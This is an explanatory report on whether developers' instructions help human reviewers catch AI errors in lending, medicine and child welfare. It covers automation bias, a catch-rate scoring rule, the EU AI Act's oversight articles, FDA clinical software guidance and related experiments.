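# Can a developer write instructions that make a downstream human reviewer effective?

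## Developers, deployers and reviewers, and how to score a review

Many organisations use AI systems they did not build. A hospital might buy software that marks suspicious regions on a scan, or a bank might buy a model that recommends whether to grant a loan. Often one of the customer's staff reviews the output before it takes effect, and the developer relies on that person to catch the system's mistakes. The developer therefore sends guidance on where the system tends to go wrong, how to check its output and when to override it. Whether such guidance makes reviewers better at catching mistakes is an empirical question, and researchers have studied parts of it since the 1990s, at first in aviation.

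The developer is the organisation that builds the system and supplies it to others (the "provider" in the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems). The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work. The reviewer is the person at the deployer who sees the output and can accept or override it. Instructions are everything the developer tells the deployer and the reviewer about the system's limits and how to review its output, whether in a manual, a training session or on screen.

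A bank might buy a credit model from a software company. The model reads a small firm's loan application and recommends approval or refusal. A loan officer then decides after seeing the recommendation and the rest of the file, which includes information the model never received, such as notes of a phone call with the owner. Bank supervisors have long wanted a person in this position. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *IRB approach* is the chapter of international banking rules for banks that use their own credit ratings to calculate capital. It explains that human judgement is needed because scoring models generally use only part of the available information, and a person has to bring in the rest.

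Suppose the developer explains in the manual that the model underrates seasonal businesses because it looks at only three months of bank statements, and advises the officer to check a full year of accounts before accepting a refusal. This is a good instruction, specific and easy to follow, but it may still have no effect.

### The path of an instruction

The advice about seasonal businesses starts in a document that the developer sends to the bank's purchasing or risk department, where someone has to turn it into guidance for loan officers. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision requires banks under this regime to have written guidance on combining the model's result with human judgement, and to focus human review on the model's known weaknesses. The bank must also document any circumstances in which the model does not work effectively, even if the vendor claims that its technology is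 proprietary. But these rules do not ensure that the guidance for loan officers includes the advice about seasonal businesses. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as work that several people and often several organisations share. Its first condition for successful monitoring is that the overseer has the right information, which a loan officer does not have if the warning stays in the risk department.

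Guidance that does reach the reviewer may go unread. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes Tesla's recall of two million vehicles in December 2023 because the controls on their Autosteer feature might not be enough to prevent misuse. The remedy was a software update that added more alerts. Drivers could read a text summary of the update but received no training, and videos of users suggest that the instructions were easy to ignore. A bank can require its staff to attend training, because it has more power over them than Tesla has over its customers.

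Instructions cannot make a reviewer remember the training session. An officer hears about seasonal businesses in March, and a florist's application arrives in October with a refusal on the screen. The officer then has to notice that a florist is a seasonal business and connect that with the refusal. Gaube and colleagues list noticing a cue and interpreting it as separate conditions, and a crowded interface or a shortage of time can prevent either.

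Remembering may not be enough either. *Automation*, a report to NASA by Skitka, describes participants in a flight simulation who correctly recalled that their gauges were accurate, yet usually followed an automated aid that contradicted the gauges. A loan officer may also fail to act because the bank hasn't given them authority to override, or because the full year of accounts takes a day to obtain. Gaube and colleagues also point to productivity targets that reward rapid acceptance of the system's output. If the bank counts files closed per day, an officer who follows the instruction has less time to close other files.

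Most of these losses happen inside the bank, where the developer has little say. But the developer does control the content of the instruction and, often, where it appears. A warning on the screen beside the florist's refusal doesn't have to pass through the risk department's folder or depend on anyone's memory of March.

### Relying too much and too little

Even instructions that reach the reviewer intact have to overcome automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated output instead of checking other available information. Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, a report for the US Army, trace the term to the psychologists Mosier and Skitka, who described automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This habit often does no harm, because the output is usually right.

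Skitka defines two kinds of error that the habit leads to when the output is wrong. In a commission error, a person follows the wrong output despite contradictory information, or without checking that information. For example, an officer might follow the model's recommendation to approve an application even though the file shows six months of unpaid suppliers. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, the model might fail to flag mismatched income figures that it would normally catch, and the officer never compares them.

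Both errors also occur outside aviation. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which correct decision support cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, while incorrect support raised them by 86.6%. When the software gave no alert about a faulty prescription, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people without the software.

In some jobs, though, reviewers can tell some wrong outputs from right ones. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined a child-welfare service where call workers use a risk score to help decide which reports need investigation. The software sometimes displayed miscalculated scores, and the workers followed those less often.

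The opposite failure is rejecting good advice. Dzindolet and colleagues use the older terms "misuse" for relying on automation too much and "disuse" for relying on it too little. Recent work mostly uses "over-reliance", which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines as accepting incorrect advice, and "under-reliance", which it defines as rejecting correct advice. Under-reliance can persist even after people learn that the advice is better than their own judgment. Dzindolet and colleagues describe students who looked for a camouflaged soldier in about 200 photographs and saw a detection program's answer only after giving their own. The students then chose whether their own answers or the program's would earn them cafeteria coupons. Among those who had learned that the program did far better, 81% chose their own.

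Instructions can also cause under-reliance. A manual full of warnings gives the officer grounds to distrust every recommendation, including the sound ones. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) discusses an earlier experiment in which some participants saw explanations that highlighted gendered features in the model's reasoning. Those participants overrode more recommendations but were no better at picking out the wrong ones.

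### The scoring rule

A fair score has to count both failures, and three quantities are enough for that. Let e be the model's error rate, the share of its outputs that are wrong. Let c be the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer overrides. Let f be the false override rate, the share of correct outputs that the reviewer overrides. In a yes/no decision, overriding a wrong output fixes an error and overriding a correct output creates one. As shares of all decisions, review fixes e·c and creates (1 − e)·f, so it reduces errors only if

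e·c > (1 − e)·f

The condition follows from how Schoeffer and colleagues break down accuracy. The model's accuracy is the share of all outputs that are correct and that the reviewer accepts, plus the share that are correct but that the reviewer overrides. Final accuracy is the first of those shares plus the share of all outputs that are wrong and that the reviewer overrides. Final accuracy minus the model's accuracy therefore equals the share of correct overrides minus the share of wrong overrides.

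If the bank's model makes 1,000 recommendations with an error rate e of 10%, 100 are wrong and 900 are right. The officer catches 30% of the wrong ones, which fixes 30 errors, and overrides 5% of the right ones, which creates 45. The bank therefore makes 115 wrong decisions with the officer, compared with 100 without.

This officer can partly tell right recommendations from wrong ones, and is six times as likely to override a wrong one. But right recommendations outnumber wrong ones nine to one, so review helps only if the officer is more than nine times as likely to override a wrong one. That requires c above 45% if f stays at 5%, or f below about 3.3% if c stays at 30%.

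The condition is harder to meet when the model is better. The table gives the catch rate a reviewer must exceed for review to reduce errors.

| Model error rate (e) | f = 1% | f = 2% | f = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3% | 6% | 15% |
| 10% | 9% | 18% | 45% |
| 5% | 19% | 38% | 95% |
| 2% | 49% | 98% | impossible |

A developer who halves the error rate from 10% to 5% can thus turn a useful reviewer into a harmful one, if the reviewer's habits stay the same. Dzindolet and colleagues report another soldier-spotting experiment that illustrates this, in which the program's answer came first. Participants erred at a rate of .27 when the program was wrong and .13 when it was right, regardless of how reliable the program was. Dzindolet and colleagues conclude that misuse was the more likely failure, and the error rates per case support that. But the totals can be estimated for two of the reliability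 levels in the experiment by treating these figures as plain error rates (an approximation, since they come from a signal-detection analysis). With a program that is right 75% of the time, people fix about 18 errors per 100 photographs and create about 10. With one that is right 90% of the time, they fix about 7 and create about 12.

The rule assumes that reversing a wrong answer makes it right and that all errors cost the same. The first assumption holds for approve-or-refuse decisions but not for interest rates, where the officer can replace one wrong figure with another. The second is rarely true in lending, because a default can lose the whole loan, while wrongly refusing a customer loses only the profit on it. A bank that knows its costs can weight the errors fixed and the errors created accordingly. If each error the officer fixes would have cost twice as much as each error the officer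 creates, the 30 fixes count as 60 and outweigh the 45 new errors.

The bank would also need e, c and f for each group, because a total over all applicants, however it is weighted, could hide who bears the errors. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) works through the cases in which a lender agrees with or overrides an uncertain credit model. The worrying case is when the lender turns a favourable recommendation into a refusal. If such overrides fall mainly on members of protected groups, review can leave those applicants worse off than the model alone would have.

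The arithmetic also requires knowing which outputs were wrong. In credit, finding out takes time and a large number of cases. *Bounds for rating override rates* (Tasche, 2012) gives an example in which an expert raises a borrower's poor rating and the borrower then defaults within a year. The override looks bad, but the default may just be bad luck. Only a significant number of such cases would show a bias.

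Tasche proposes comparing the override rate with the model's expected error rate. If the override rate is higher, either experts are changing correct ratings to wrong ones or the model is worse than the bank believed. Schoeffer and colleagues add a firm limit: once the override rate exceeds twice the model's error rate, review necessarily lowers accuracy. For a model that is right 90% of the time, the limit is 20%. An officer who overrides more than 200 of 1,000 recommendations reverses more than 100 correct ones, even if they catch all 100 errors.

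Staying under these limits is weak evidence that a reviewer is effective. The officer in the example overrides 75 recommendations in 1,000, well under both limits, and still does harm. If the model is more accurate than a coin toss, a reviewer who cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones never improves accuracy on average, however rarely they override it. So it matters that the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision tells banks to identify overrides and track their performance separately. Tasche cites one study, mostly of banks outside the Basel regime for internal ratings, which found that loan officers' widespread use of discretion may not make their assessments more accurate.

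*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) gives a full set of figures from an experiment. In it, 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars judged whether asking prices were reasonable, with advice from an AI system that was wrong in 25% of cases. Participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all decisions and wrong advice in 9.7%, which puts f at about 28% and c at about 39%. They were right about 64% of the time, but would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted all the advice. To do better than that at the same f, they would have needed a c above 83%.

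The same experiment shows why accuracy alone is a poor test of anything a developer gives to reviewers. Some participants saw only the system's overall advice. Others also saw its separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications, with written reasons for each. Accuracy was 61.8% with the plain display and 66.9% with the fuller one, because people agreed with the system more often when they saw the fuller display. From the plain display to the fuller one, f fell from about 32% to 23% and c fell from 44% to 35%, though the differences in c across the four versions of the display could be due to chance. A developer who measured only accuracy would conclude that the fuller display had made people better reviewers, but there was no sign that it helped them spot more of the system's mistakes.

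The value of an instruction therefore depends on its effect on both c and f. Suppose the bank's developer adds a general warning to be sceptical, which raises the officer's c from 30% to 40% and f from 5% to 8%. The officer now fixes 40 errors and creates 72, so the bank makes 132 wrong decisions, up from 115. The advice about seasonal businesses might do better. If 40 of the model's 100 errors concern seasonal firms, and the advice helps the officer catch 30 of those instead of 12 while f stays at 5%, the officer fixes 48 errors and creates 45. The bank then makes 97 wrong decisions, compared with 115 before the advice and 100 with no officer.

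## What the law and documentation standards ask the instructions to say

A developer that sells its credit model in the European Union may soon have to disclose a weakness like the one with seasonal businesses. The EU's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, and the European Commission's online overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives credit scoring and CV-sorting software as examples. The lending category covers only individuals, so it probably includes a florist who trades in their own name but not one that is a limited company.

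Article 13 of the Act lists what the instructions must contain, Article 14 sets out what the reviewer must be able to do, and Article 26 lists the deployer's obligations.

### The AI Act's three articles

Article 13 requires instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". The table shows the required items that matter most to a reviewer, with examples of what the developer of the bank's model might write. It omits items that have little to do with review, such as the developer's contact details and the hardware the system needs.

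| Required content | Possible entry in the credit model's manual |
|---|---|
| Expected accuracy, and known circumstances that may affect it | The model is wrong in 10% of cases, and more often for seasonal businesses |
| Performance for specific groups of people, "when appropriate" | Error rates by applicants' age and sex |
| Information for interpreting the output, "where applicable" | What a score just below the cut-off means |
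| Human oversight measures | Check a full year of accounts before accepting a refusal |

The first row covers seasonal businesses, so a developer that knows about the problem has to report it. But Article 13 requires only that the information be accessible and comprehensible to deployers, so a manual that never leaves the bank's risk department could meet that requirement. The developer also has to report something close to the error rate e, but no item in the list requires the catch rate c or the false override rate f. Instructions are also hard to make both concise and complete, because a full account of the circumstances that affect accuracy could run to many pages, while a loan officer may have a few minutes per file.

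The reviewer comes in with Article 14. Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with suitable interfaces. They can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. They must also supply the system in a way that enables reviewers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand its capacities and limitations and watch for anomalies
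- remain aware that they may over-rely on its output (automation bias)
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- intervene or stop the system safely

Over-reliance is the only human failing on this list. The list omits the opposite failure, rejecting correct outputs, so it is aimed more at raising c than at keeping f low. The general warning to be sceptical might well have made the officer more aware of automation bias, even though it did the bank more harm than good.

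Article 14 prescribes a specific review procedure only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. This requirement does not apply to policing, migration or border control where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

Article 26 gives the manual some legal force, because deployers must take measures to ensure that they use the system according to its instructions. If the manual tells officers to check a full year of accounts before accepting a refusal, the bank can't simply ignore it. The bank must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. That addresses the problem in the previous section, where the officer had no authority to override the system.

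However, the deployer remains free to organise its own resources. The bank still decides how many files an officer has to close per day, unless the target is so high that the officer lacks the "necessary support", a phrase the article doesn't define. Deployers must also monitor the system, report risks to the developer and keep the system's logs for at least six months. Banks meet the general monitoring duty by complying with financial-services rules on internal governance.

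### The dates and the missing standards

None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment adopted in 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

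The Act presumes that a developer who follows these "harmonised standards" complies with the corresponding requirements. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one such standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

The standard on human oversight is still a draft. The German standards body DIN published it in August 2026 as part of the *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and the public could comment until 7 October. It has clauses on making reviewers aware of automation bias, testing for automation bias, training material and instructions for use. The two clauses on automation bias together fill less than one of the draft's roughly 30 pages. If the testing clause stays in the final version, it could matter more than the awareness clause, because it might oblige developers to find out whether their measures work.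 *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) discusses how such tests could be done. A companion standard on transparency, relevant to Article 13, is also still in development, according to Portail Qualité's *Fiche technique AI Act standards*, a list from the Luxembourg government.

The European Commission has not filled the gap. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only which systems count as high-risk, and leave the duties of developers and deployers to later guidelines. Some national authorities have published guidance before the Commission. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, revised its *Human oversight guideline* (2025) in December 2025 and planned to update it again once the Omnibus passed.

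### Can a developer be responsible for a bank's automation bias?

The Act explicitly places the duty concerning automation bias on the developer, but the bias occurs among the deployer's reviewers. The legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that this division doesn't match what psychologists know about the causes. The research they review links the bias to tiredness, conscientiousness, training, accountability, workload, task difficulty, the social environment and interface design. A developer controls the interface and the content of the instructions but can do little about a reviewer's workload.

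Laux and Ruschemeier also see a considerable risk that developers will consider the duty met once the manual warns that people tend to over-rely on automated recommendations. They reject that reading because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and a warning that doesn't change how people review the recommendations doesn't meet that requirement.

A developer could also encourage too many overrides, for example by displaying doubts about each output. This may be the safest course for the developer, since the Act names only over-reliance. The extra false overrides would harm the bank and any applicants whose sound approvals its officers reversed, rather than the developer.

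Enforcement is difficult under either reading. Awareness is a state of mind, and an authority can rarely tell from one bad decision whether automation bias caused it. An officer who accepted a wrong refusal may have checked the file and reached the same conclusion. The authority would need many decisions, or would have to re-run the review as an experiment, which Laux and Ruschemeier expect to be too slow and expensive. They think expert testimony is the most practical route for now. An expert could examine what the reviewers had been told, or check time stamps for signs that they weren't paying attention, such as a run of refusals accepted after four seconds each.

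The authority would also have to know which decisions were wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier give an example from hiring in which the developer sets its own fairness threshold, requiring each group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the most successful group's. The software then selects three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is below the threshold, but selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal, so the deployer may conclude that nothing unfair happened. EU anti-discrimination law has no fixed percentage that would settle the matter, since it has relied more on context than on statistics.

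There is still a good case for starting with the developer. It has tested the model and may know about the seasonal businesses before any bank does. It can also fix a confusing screen once for all its customers. The focus on developers follows the EU's approach to product safety, and Laux and Ruschemeier acknowledge that the developer controls the interface and the instructions.

The vague wording is also defensible, because the causes of automation bias are still uncertain and a fixed list of measures would suit some workplaces badly. The Commission's own experiment on hiring and lending is part of the effort to learn more about those causes. Legislators may also have emphasised over-reliance deliberately, preferring some mistaken overrides to a gradual transfer of decisions from people to machines.

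These arguments justify giving the developer a duty, but they don't justify leaving out the bank's workload. Laux and Ruschemeier think the Act can be read to include it. If competence, training and support under Article 26 have to suit the aims of Article 14, deployers must also promote awareness of automation bias as far as they control its causes. They call this reading plausible, but no court can rule on it until the duties apply. They also propose that the standards refer to the current state of research, which developers, and ideally deployers, would have to keep up with. Testing each review arrangement for automation bias might be the best measure, but they doubt that legislators would impose that cost on every high-risk system, and suggest a checklist verified by psychologists instead.

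A decision made in compliance with the AI Act may still count as automated under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice considered whether the final lending decision rested decisively on the automated score. As Laux and Ruschemeier read the judgment, a decision can count as automated even when the loan officer has real power to depart from the score. So a bank could train its officers about automation bias, follow the manual and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

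### Clinical software in the United States

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system is still classified as high-risk if a human reviews its output. The law firm Arthur Cox, in *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems*, reports the Commission's reasoning that human involvement doesn't change a system's purpose or the area in which people use it. Under American law, by contrast, clinical software may escape regulation as a medical device if a clinician can review the basis for its recommendations.

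The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 created the exemption and set four criteria for it. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that software which analyses medical images fails one of them, so the program from the previous section that marks suspicious regions on a scan is a device. A program that suggests a drug based on a patient's records might qualify, but it would have to meet the fourth criterion. According to Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support CDS software guidance* (2026), the software must be intended to let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they aren't meant to rely primarily on them.

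This criterion concerns the software's purpose. Clinicians may still rely on the software, as Skitka's participants relied on the faulty aid even though they had gauges.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets the criteria in guidance that is not legally binding. It revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced that version on 29 January with the current *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) report that the FDA's commissioner said the January revisions would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation", and that the agency made them without asking for public comment.

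The revision changed how the FDA treats automation bias. Previously, a high level of automation or an urgent decision could count against the claim that software merely supports a clinician's judgment. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* reports that the FDA dropped both factors from that test, which gives developers more room to avoid device regulation. The concern remains under the fourth criterion. According to the training provider CITI Program, software for critical, time-sensitive decisions generally fails this criterion because the clinician has no time to review the basis for the software's recommendation.

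According to CITI Program, the same guidance recommends that the software or its labelling include plain-language descriptions of the intended users and patients, the required inputs, the algorithm's known limitations, and a summary of how the developer built and validated it. The output itself should give context, such as missing or unusual inputs. A note that this patient's kidney test is missing, for example, may help a reviewer more than the other information because it appears with the case it applies to.

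Software that does count as a device must carry labelling with the hazards and precautions practitioners need to know to use it safely. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices includes a sample model card (a short summary of a model's uses and performance) and advice on testing whether users can understand the information.

Separate federal rules cover electronic health records. The HTI-1 rule, which the health department's office for health IT issued in 2024, requires developers of certified records software to give users access to 31 facts about each predictive model they supply. These include the model's intended use, known risks and measures of its validity. In December 2025 the same office proposed removing these requirements to reduce the burden on developers.

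### Labels, model cards and usage policies

Developers had begun to standardise this information before the law required it. In 2019, *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, by Mitchell and colleagues, proposed the model card, which sets out a model's intended uses, its training and test data, and its performance, broken down by groups of people or conditions. A bank could use one to compare products or to notice that a developer never tested its model on small firms. But the format has to serve many readers, including other developers and policymakers, and isn't designed for an officer with a few minutes to decide on a florist's application. The "system cards" that AI laboratories publish with their largest models are even less suited to the officer's task, and often run to more than a hundred pages.

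The "Model Facts" label, which Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Presenting Machine Learning Model Information to Clinical End Users*, is for a narrower audience of clinicians who make decisions with the help of a model. The one-page label is meant to tell them when and how to use the model's output, and when and how not to. That is closer to what a reviewer needs than accuracy figures alone. But Sendak and colleagues based their case for the label on the risk to uninformed clinicians, and did not test whether it improves clinicians' decisions.

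AI laboratories that sell general-purpose models don't know what each customer will build, so they often can't describe the reviewer's task. Their usage policies require a reviewer instead. OpenAI's policies of October 2025 prohibit automating high-stakes decisions without human review in areas such as employment, credit and medicine. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 requires a qualified professional to review outputs in areas such as law and healthcare when the product serves consumers directly. A company that builds a loan assistant on one of these models learns from such a policy that it may need a reviewer, but it has to work out for itself which errors the reviewer should look for and write the instructions.

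No published experiment appears to have measured c and f with and without a Model Facts label, a model card or a usage policy. Researchers have tested some of their components, such as accuracy figures and descriptions of the cases in which a model fails. The results depend heavily on the wording, which the formats leave to the developer. Under "known limitations", the developer of the credit model could write that accuracy may vary for businesses unlike those in the training data. This would be true and fit any of the formats, but the loan officer can't see the training data, so she can't tell whether the florist is such a business.

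## Which model errors a reviewer can see

An instruction about an error is useless if nothing the reviewer sees would reveal that error, as with the warning about unfamiliar training data. So before writing instructions, a developer should collect wrong outputs from its own tests and from its customers, then work out what information would have revealed each error and who has that information.

### Four kinds of error

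| Kind of error | Example in lending | What would reveal it | Who has that information |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-screen error | The model takes a monthly income of €2,400 as €240, and the bank statement beside the recommendation shows the right figure | The material on the screen | The loan officer |
| Missing-input error | The model uses an applicant's old salary, and a new payslip shows a higher one | A document or conversation the model never received | The loan officer, the applicant or another department |
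| Pattern error | The model wrongly refuses women more often than men | Statistics on many decisions | The developer or the bank's risk department |
| Hindsight error | An applicant with a sound file loses their job and defaults | The outcome | The bank, months or years later |

On-screen errors are the easiest to write instructions for, because the developer only has to tell the officer where to look. The officer may still follow the model, as Skitka's participants followed the faulty aid. For some of these errors, a software check is better than an instruction, because software can compare two income figures more reliably than a tired officer can.

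Whether an officer can see a missing-input error depends on the bank as much as on the model. A payslip, for example, can reveal the error only if the bank asks for payslips. The developer therefore has to find out what information each bank's reviewers have, because a single manual for all banks will be wrong for some.

A reviewer can't see pattern errors in any single file. In the hiring example from Laux and Ruschemeier, each of the 20 decisions can look reasonable by itself, and only a comparison of the selection rates for women and men suggests a problem. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, distinguish such unfair outputs from inaccurate ones. Drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, is just as hard to see when reviewing one case at a time. Gaube and colleagues therefore separate real-time oversight of single outputs from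 "systemic" oversight of aggregate data. In their example, a radiologist corrects one patient's report while a system designer watches for drift across many reports.

A developer can pass such statistics on to the reviewer. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants judged parole cases alone, with AI advice, and with AI advice plus a visual display of the AI's bias. The display made the decisions fairer, but decisions can become fairer overall without people finding the individual mistakes. An officer who learns that the model refuses too many women still needs information in the file to tell which women it refused wrongly. Correcting the model is usually the better response, and only the developer can do that.

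No reviewer can see an error that only the outcome reveals. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes two loan applications with identical details and the same AI recommendation. One borrower repays and the other defaults. Judged by outcomes, the loan officer should have followed the AI in one case and overruled it in the other, although nobody could have told the two apart. Fok and Weld instead propose that the officer should follow the AI whenever it is more likely than the officer to be right. If a loan is refused, nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid it.

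These errors also limit the catch rate c. Suppose 35 of the bank model's 100 errors are hindsight errors. Even the best officer could then catch only 65, apart from lucky guesses. After the advice about seasonal businesses, the officer in the earlier example caught 48, which is 48% of all the errors but nearly three quarters of the 65 that could be caught.

### When the reviewer sees only what the model saw

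Suppose the officer reads the same bank statements as the model, but the model is right on 90% of files and the officer, working alone, on 75%. In a yes/no decision, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree, so in every 1,000 files the model is right in 150 more of the disagreements than the officer. If officers always insist on their own view, the bank's accuracy falls to 75%. They can improve on the model only by picking out the disagreements in which they are right, and little in the statements helps them do that.

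Suppose a model recommends refusing personal loans to 100 applicants, all with three months of statements that show a similar low income. Refusal is right for 80 of them and wrong for 20, most of whom have just started better-paid jobs. The loan officer can't tell from the statements which refusals are wrong. If the officer approves ten applicants on instinct, on average two approvals fix an error and eight create one. The bank then makes 26 wrong decisions, compared with 20 if the officer had followed the model. A payslip can help by showing the officer which applicants now earn more.

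Now the officer asks all 100 for their latest payslip. It shows a higher salary for 16 of the 20 whom the model wrongly refused, and for 8 of the other 80. Those 8 have too much debt to repay a loan even on the higher salary. The officer approves all 24, which fixes 16 errors and creates 8, so the bank makes 12 wrong decisions. The officer now has a document that the model never received, but is no better at judging credit than before.

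Theoretical work supports this. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyses an ideal decision-maker who knows exactly how their own information relates to the AI's. Access to the AI can never make this person's decisions worse, but the benefit shrinks as the two sets of information overlap. The same reasoning applies to what a reviewer adds to a model, so an ideal reviewer whose information overlapped completely with the model's would add nothing. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) show that if the person and the AI each tend to be right where the other is wrong, the person can use strategies that guarantee better results on average. Shared inputs make this pattern less likely, because a misleading bank statement is likely to cause errors by both the model and the officer.

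Real reviewers do much worse than an ideal reviewer would. *ComplLLM* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which teams of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone.

Recognisable cases that the model handles badly are an exception. Fok and Weld mention experienced photographers, who leave the camera's exposure on automatic but override it for snowy landscapes. The photographer needs to know that snow is a problem, but doesn't need to be better than the camera in general or to have information that it lacks. A developer can give reviewers this kind of knowledge by describing the cases in which its model fails.

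### Call workers and the faulty scores

Call workers screening reports of child abuse and neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, followed miscalculated risk scores less often than correct ones. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that used administrative records to produce a risk score from 1 to 20. The tool also flagged the highest-risk cases as "mandatory", and workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate those cases.

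The county later discovered that a fault had fed the tool wrong inputs, often zeros in place of real entries. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova compared the scores workers had seen up to December 2017 with the scores the tool should have displayed. Most of the displayed scores were correct or close. Among cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, workers chose to investigate almost 60% of those whose score was too low and around 30% of the rest. Investigators opened a case for more than half of the families they visited in the first group, compared with 15% in the second, which suggests that the workers had picked up real risk.

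The workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They overrode 43% of the mandatory flags that shouldn't have appeared, compared with 34% of all mandatory flags. Below the top range of scores, they showed no clear sign of discounting inflated scores.

They had plenty of other information. They heard the call, which the tool did not use, and they could open the administrative records, where the correct entries were still available. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the records without it. De-Arteaga and her co-authors ask whether workers hired later would do as well.

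This was an unusually favourable test, because the tool was wrong about facts that the workers could look up. If it had given a correct fact too much weight, the workers couldn't have found the mistake in the records. They may not have noticed that particular scores were wrong, because anyone who relies partly on the call will disagree more often with a score that doesn't fit the family's real situation. That still prevents errors, but it depends more on the workers having and using their own information than on skill at judging the tool.

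A newer randomised trial supports this reading. *Better Together?* (2025) reports that child-protection workers with access to an algorithm shifted investigations towards children at greater risk, without following its predictions mechanically. Injury admissions among children fell by 21%. Notes from the workers' discussions suggest that the algorithm drew their attention to information that complemented the algorithm.

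Even so, some of the Allegheny workers didn't know what their tool left out. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2022) cites interviews in which call workers were unsure what information the model had and wanted the interface to explain it. Some didn't know that it had no access to the call, which a developer could tell them in one sentence.

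### Telling people what the model does not know

That sentence may not improve decisions, though. Holstein and colleagues tested similar advice on 664 people in the United States who estimated house prices with help from a model. Participants saw eight facts about each house. The researchers withheld three of these from the model: the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating, and a rating of the materials and finish. This reduced the model's accuracy from about 81% to 70%. Participants practised on 12 houses, learning the true price after each one, and then estimated 12 more without feedback.

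One group received no advice about the missing facts. Another read a notice at the start that listed them. A third group read the same notice and then saw the three facts highlighted for every house, with a reminder that the model didn't have them.

Participants with more experience of browsing for homes tended to rely on their own reading of the facts and give the model less weight, but when they saw constant reminders, they more often started from the model's figure and adjusted it for what was missing. Neither the constant reminders nor the single notice made a statistically significant difference to accuracy overall. On average, participants came closer to the true price than the model by about $17,500 with no advice, $15,600 with the single notice and $20,200 with constant reminders.

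The single notice increased errors among less experienced people. Holstein and colleagues suspect that it lowered their trust in the model without showing them how to use it better. The general warning to be sceptical carries the same risk. Constant reminders about specific facts seemed to prevent the increase, possibly because people then knew what to doubt.

The experiment may understate what such advice can do. Participants had only eight facts to scan and could learn from the feedback which ones the model had missed. In their comments afterwards, 80% mentioned at least one of the missing facts, whether or not they had received advice. A call worker, by contrast, has hundreds of data fields and rarely learns the outcome the same day.

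Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong found clearer benefits in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*. They began with a habit they call naïve advice weighting, in which people average their own estimate with the algorithm's, using the same weights every time. Suppose the credit model puts an applicant's risk of default at 20% and the officer puts it at 10%. An officer who always splits the difference gets 15%. If the officer's estimate rests on a new payslip that the model hasn't seen, 15% gives the payslip too little weight. If the officer knows nothing that the model doesn't, averaging only moves the officer away from the model's better estimate.

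In the first experiment, people forecast demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help, and this habit of averaging raised their errors by 20% to 61%. In the second, the researchers made clear which information the algorithm used, and errors fell by 25%. In the third, they steered people away from averaging and towards changing the algorithm's forecast only to account for information it lacked, and errors fell by 34%. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* gives a theoretical reason to expect this. Because human estimates contain random error, asking people how far to adjust a forecast for information the algorithm lacks gives more accurate results than asking for their own forecast.

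The two sets of experiments are reasonably consistent. Holstein and colleagues told people which facts the model lacked and let them decide how to respond. The most effective version in the other study also changed how people used what they knew. For the bank, that suggests an instruction like "start from the model's recommendation, and depart from it only if you can name something in the file that the model did not use". But both studies measured the accuracy of numerical estimates, so neither shows how such an instruction would affect c and f when an officer can only approve or refuse.

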